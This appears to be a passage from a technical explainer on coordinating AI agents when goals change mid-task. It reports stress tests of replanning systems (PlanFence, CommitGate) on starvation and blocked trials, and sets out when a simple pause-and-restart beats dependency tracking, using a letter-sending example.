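| Current output per second | 9.8 tokens | 54.0 tokens |
| Median wait for the final version's first token | 87 seconds, counting only the three that produced output | 0.4 seconds |

With ordinary aborts, up to 22 superseded runs were active at once, so the server spent most of its time on them. The final versions waited behind them, and six of the nine had produced nothing when the test ended. Processing prompts in smaller pieces didn't help.

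This was a stress test that took its timing from real sessions but used artificial prompts, with no text in common between successive versions. At 751 interruptions a month, or about 25 a day, a server would seldom have two minutes like these unless it handled many more users.

An agent can also fail to finish because it never has enough time to write a valid plan. Chen and colleagues tested this for PlanFence, which allows only one replacement plan. They ran 30 trials at each setting, with an artificial delay in place of the model. By the same reasoning as in the restart formula, the chance that no change arrives during a delay of δ seconds is e^(−λδ), where λ is now the rate of changes per second. The share of trials that completed was close to this prediction.

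| Changes per second | Delay for replanning | Expected to finish, of 30 | Finished, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 second | 23.4 | 22 |
| 0.25 | 2 seconds | 18.2 | 16 |
| 1 | 1 second | 11.0 | 9 |
| 1 | 2 seconds | 4.1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 second | 4.1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 seconds | 0.5 | 0 |

PlanFence blocked nearly all the trials that didn't finish, including all 30 at the highest rate of change. Two others failed at startup. Unlimited replanning would avoid the blocks, but at two changes per second and a two-second delay, an agent would need about 55 attempts on average. When the changes affected only an unrelated item, all 30 trials finished even at the highest rate, so it helps to declare only the dependencies an action has.

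Starvation can occur even if no user changes anything. In CommitGate's tests, 16 workers tried to update the same record at the same time, each with an approval for its current version. One succeeded, which raised the version and invalidated the other 15 approvals. When the workers updated different records and their reservations lasted long enough, nearly all of them succeeded. A goal register avoids this problem as long as sending a letter doesn't raise the goal version.

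When revisions come in bursts, the register should end the old version's authority as soon as each revision arrives, but the orchestrator can wait until a few seconds have passed without another before it assigns new work. Eight corrections in a row would then cause one restart instead of eight, though a correction that arrives alone would also be followed by a short delay.

### When to pause and restart

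In a simple restart, the orchestrator pauses the whole job, discards all unfinished work and starts again from the new goal. The mail service still has to refuse late requests, such as the letters to Italy, and the company still needs a record of what it has already sent. But the system does not need lineage, separate versions for each country or rules for reusing old results.

This is the better choice under the following conditions:

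- The work that has to start again is short compared with the time between revisions. With one revision an hour, restarting adds about 5% to a six-minute task and 30% to a half-hour task. If version checks cost a steady 8% and saved all the work, restarting would be cheaper for tasks of up to about nine minutes.
- Most revisions affect most of the job, so there is little to keep.
- The system can stop every worker, or at least block every effect, while it is paused.
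- The unfinished work has had no outside effects, or the system has a complete record of them.
- Unaffected work can wait. A few minutes' delay is harmless for letters to Canada but might not be for an agent that controls a machine.
- Nobody has recorded what each result depends on, so the system couldn't safely keep a result anyway.

At 10:05, the price notices meet most of these conditions. Discarding the three tasks in progress would waste at most 30 minutes of the 20 hours of model time, which hardly justifies a detailed record of dependencies. The record would be easier to justify if the subagents had written 6,000 unsent letters, because discarding those would waste ten hours of model time.
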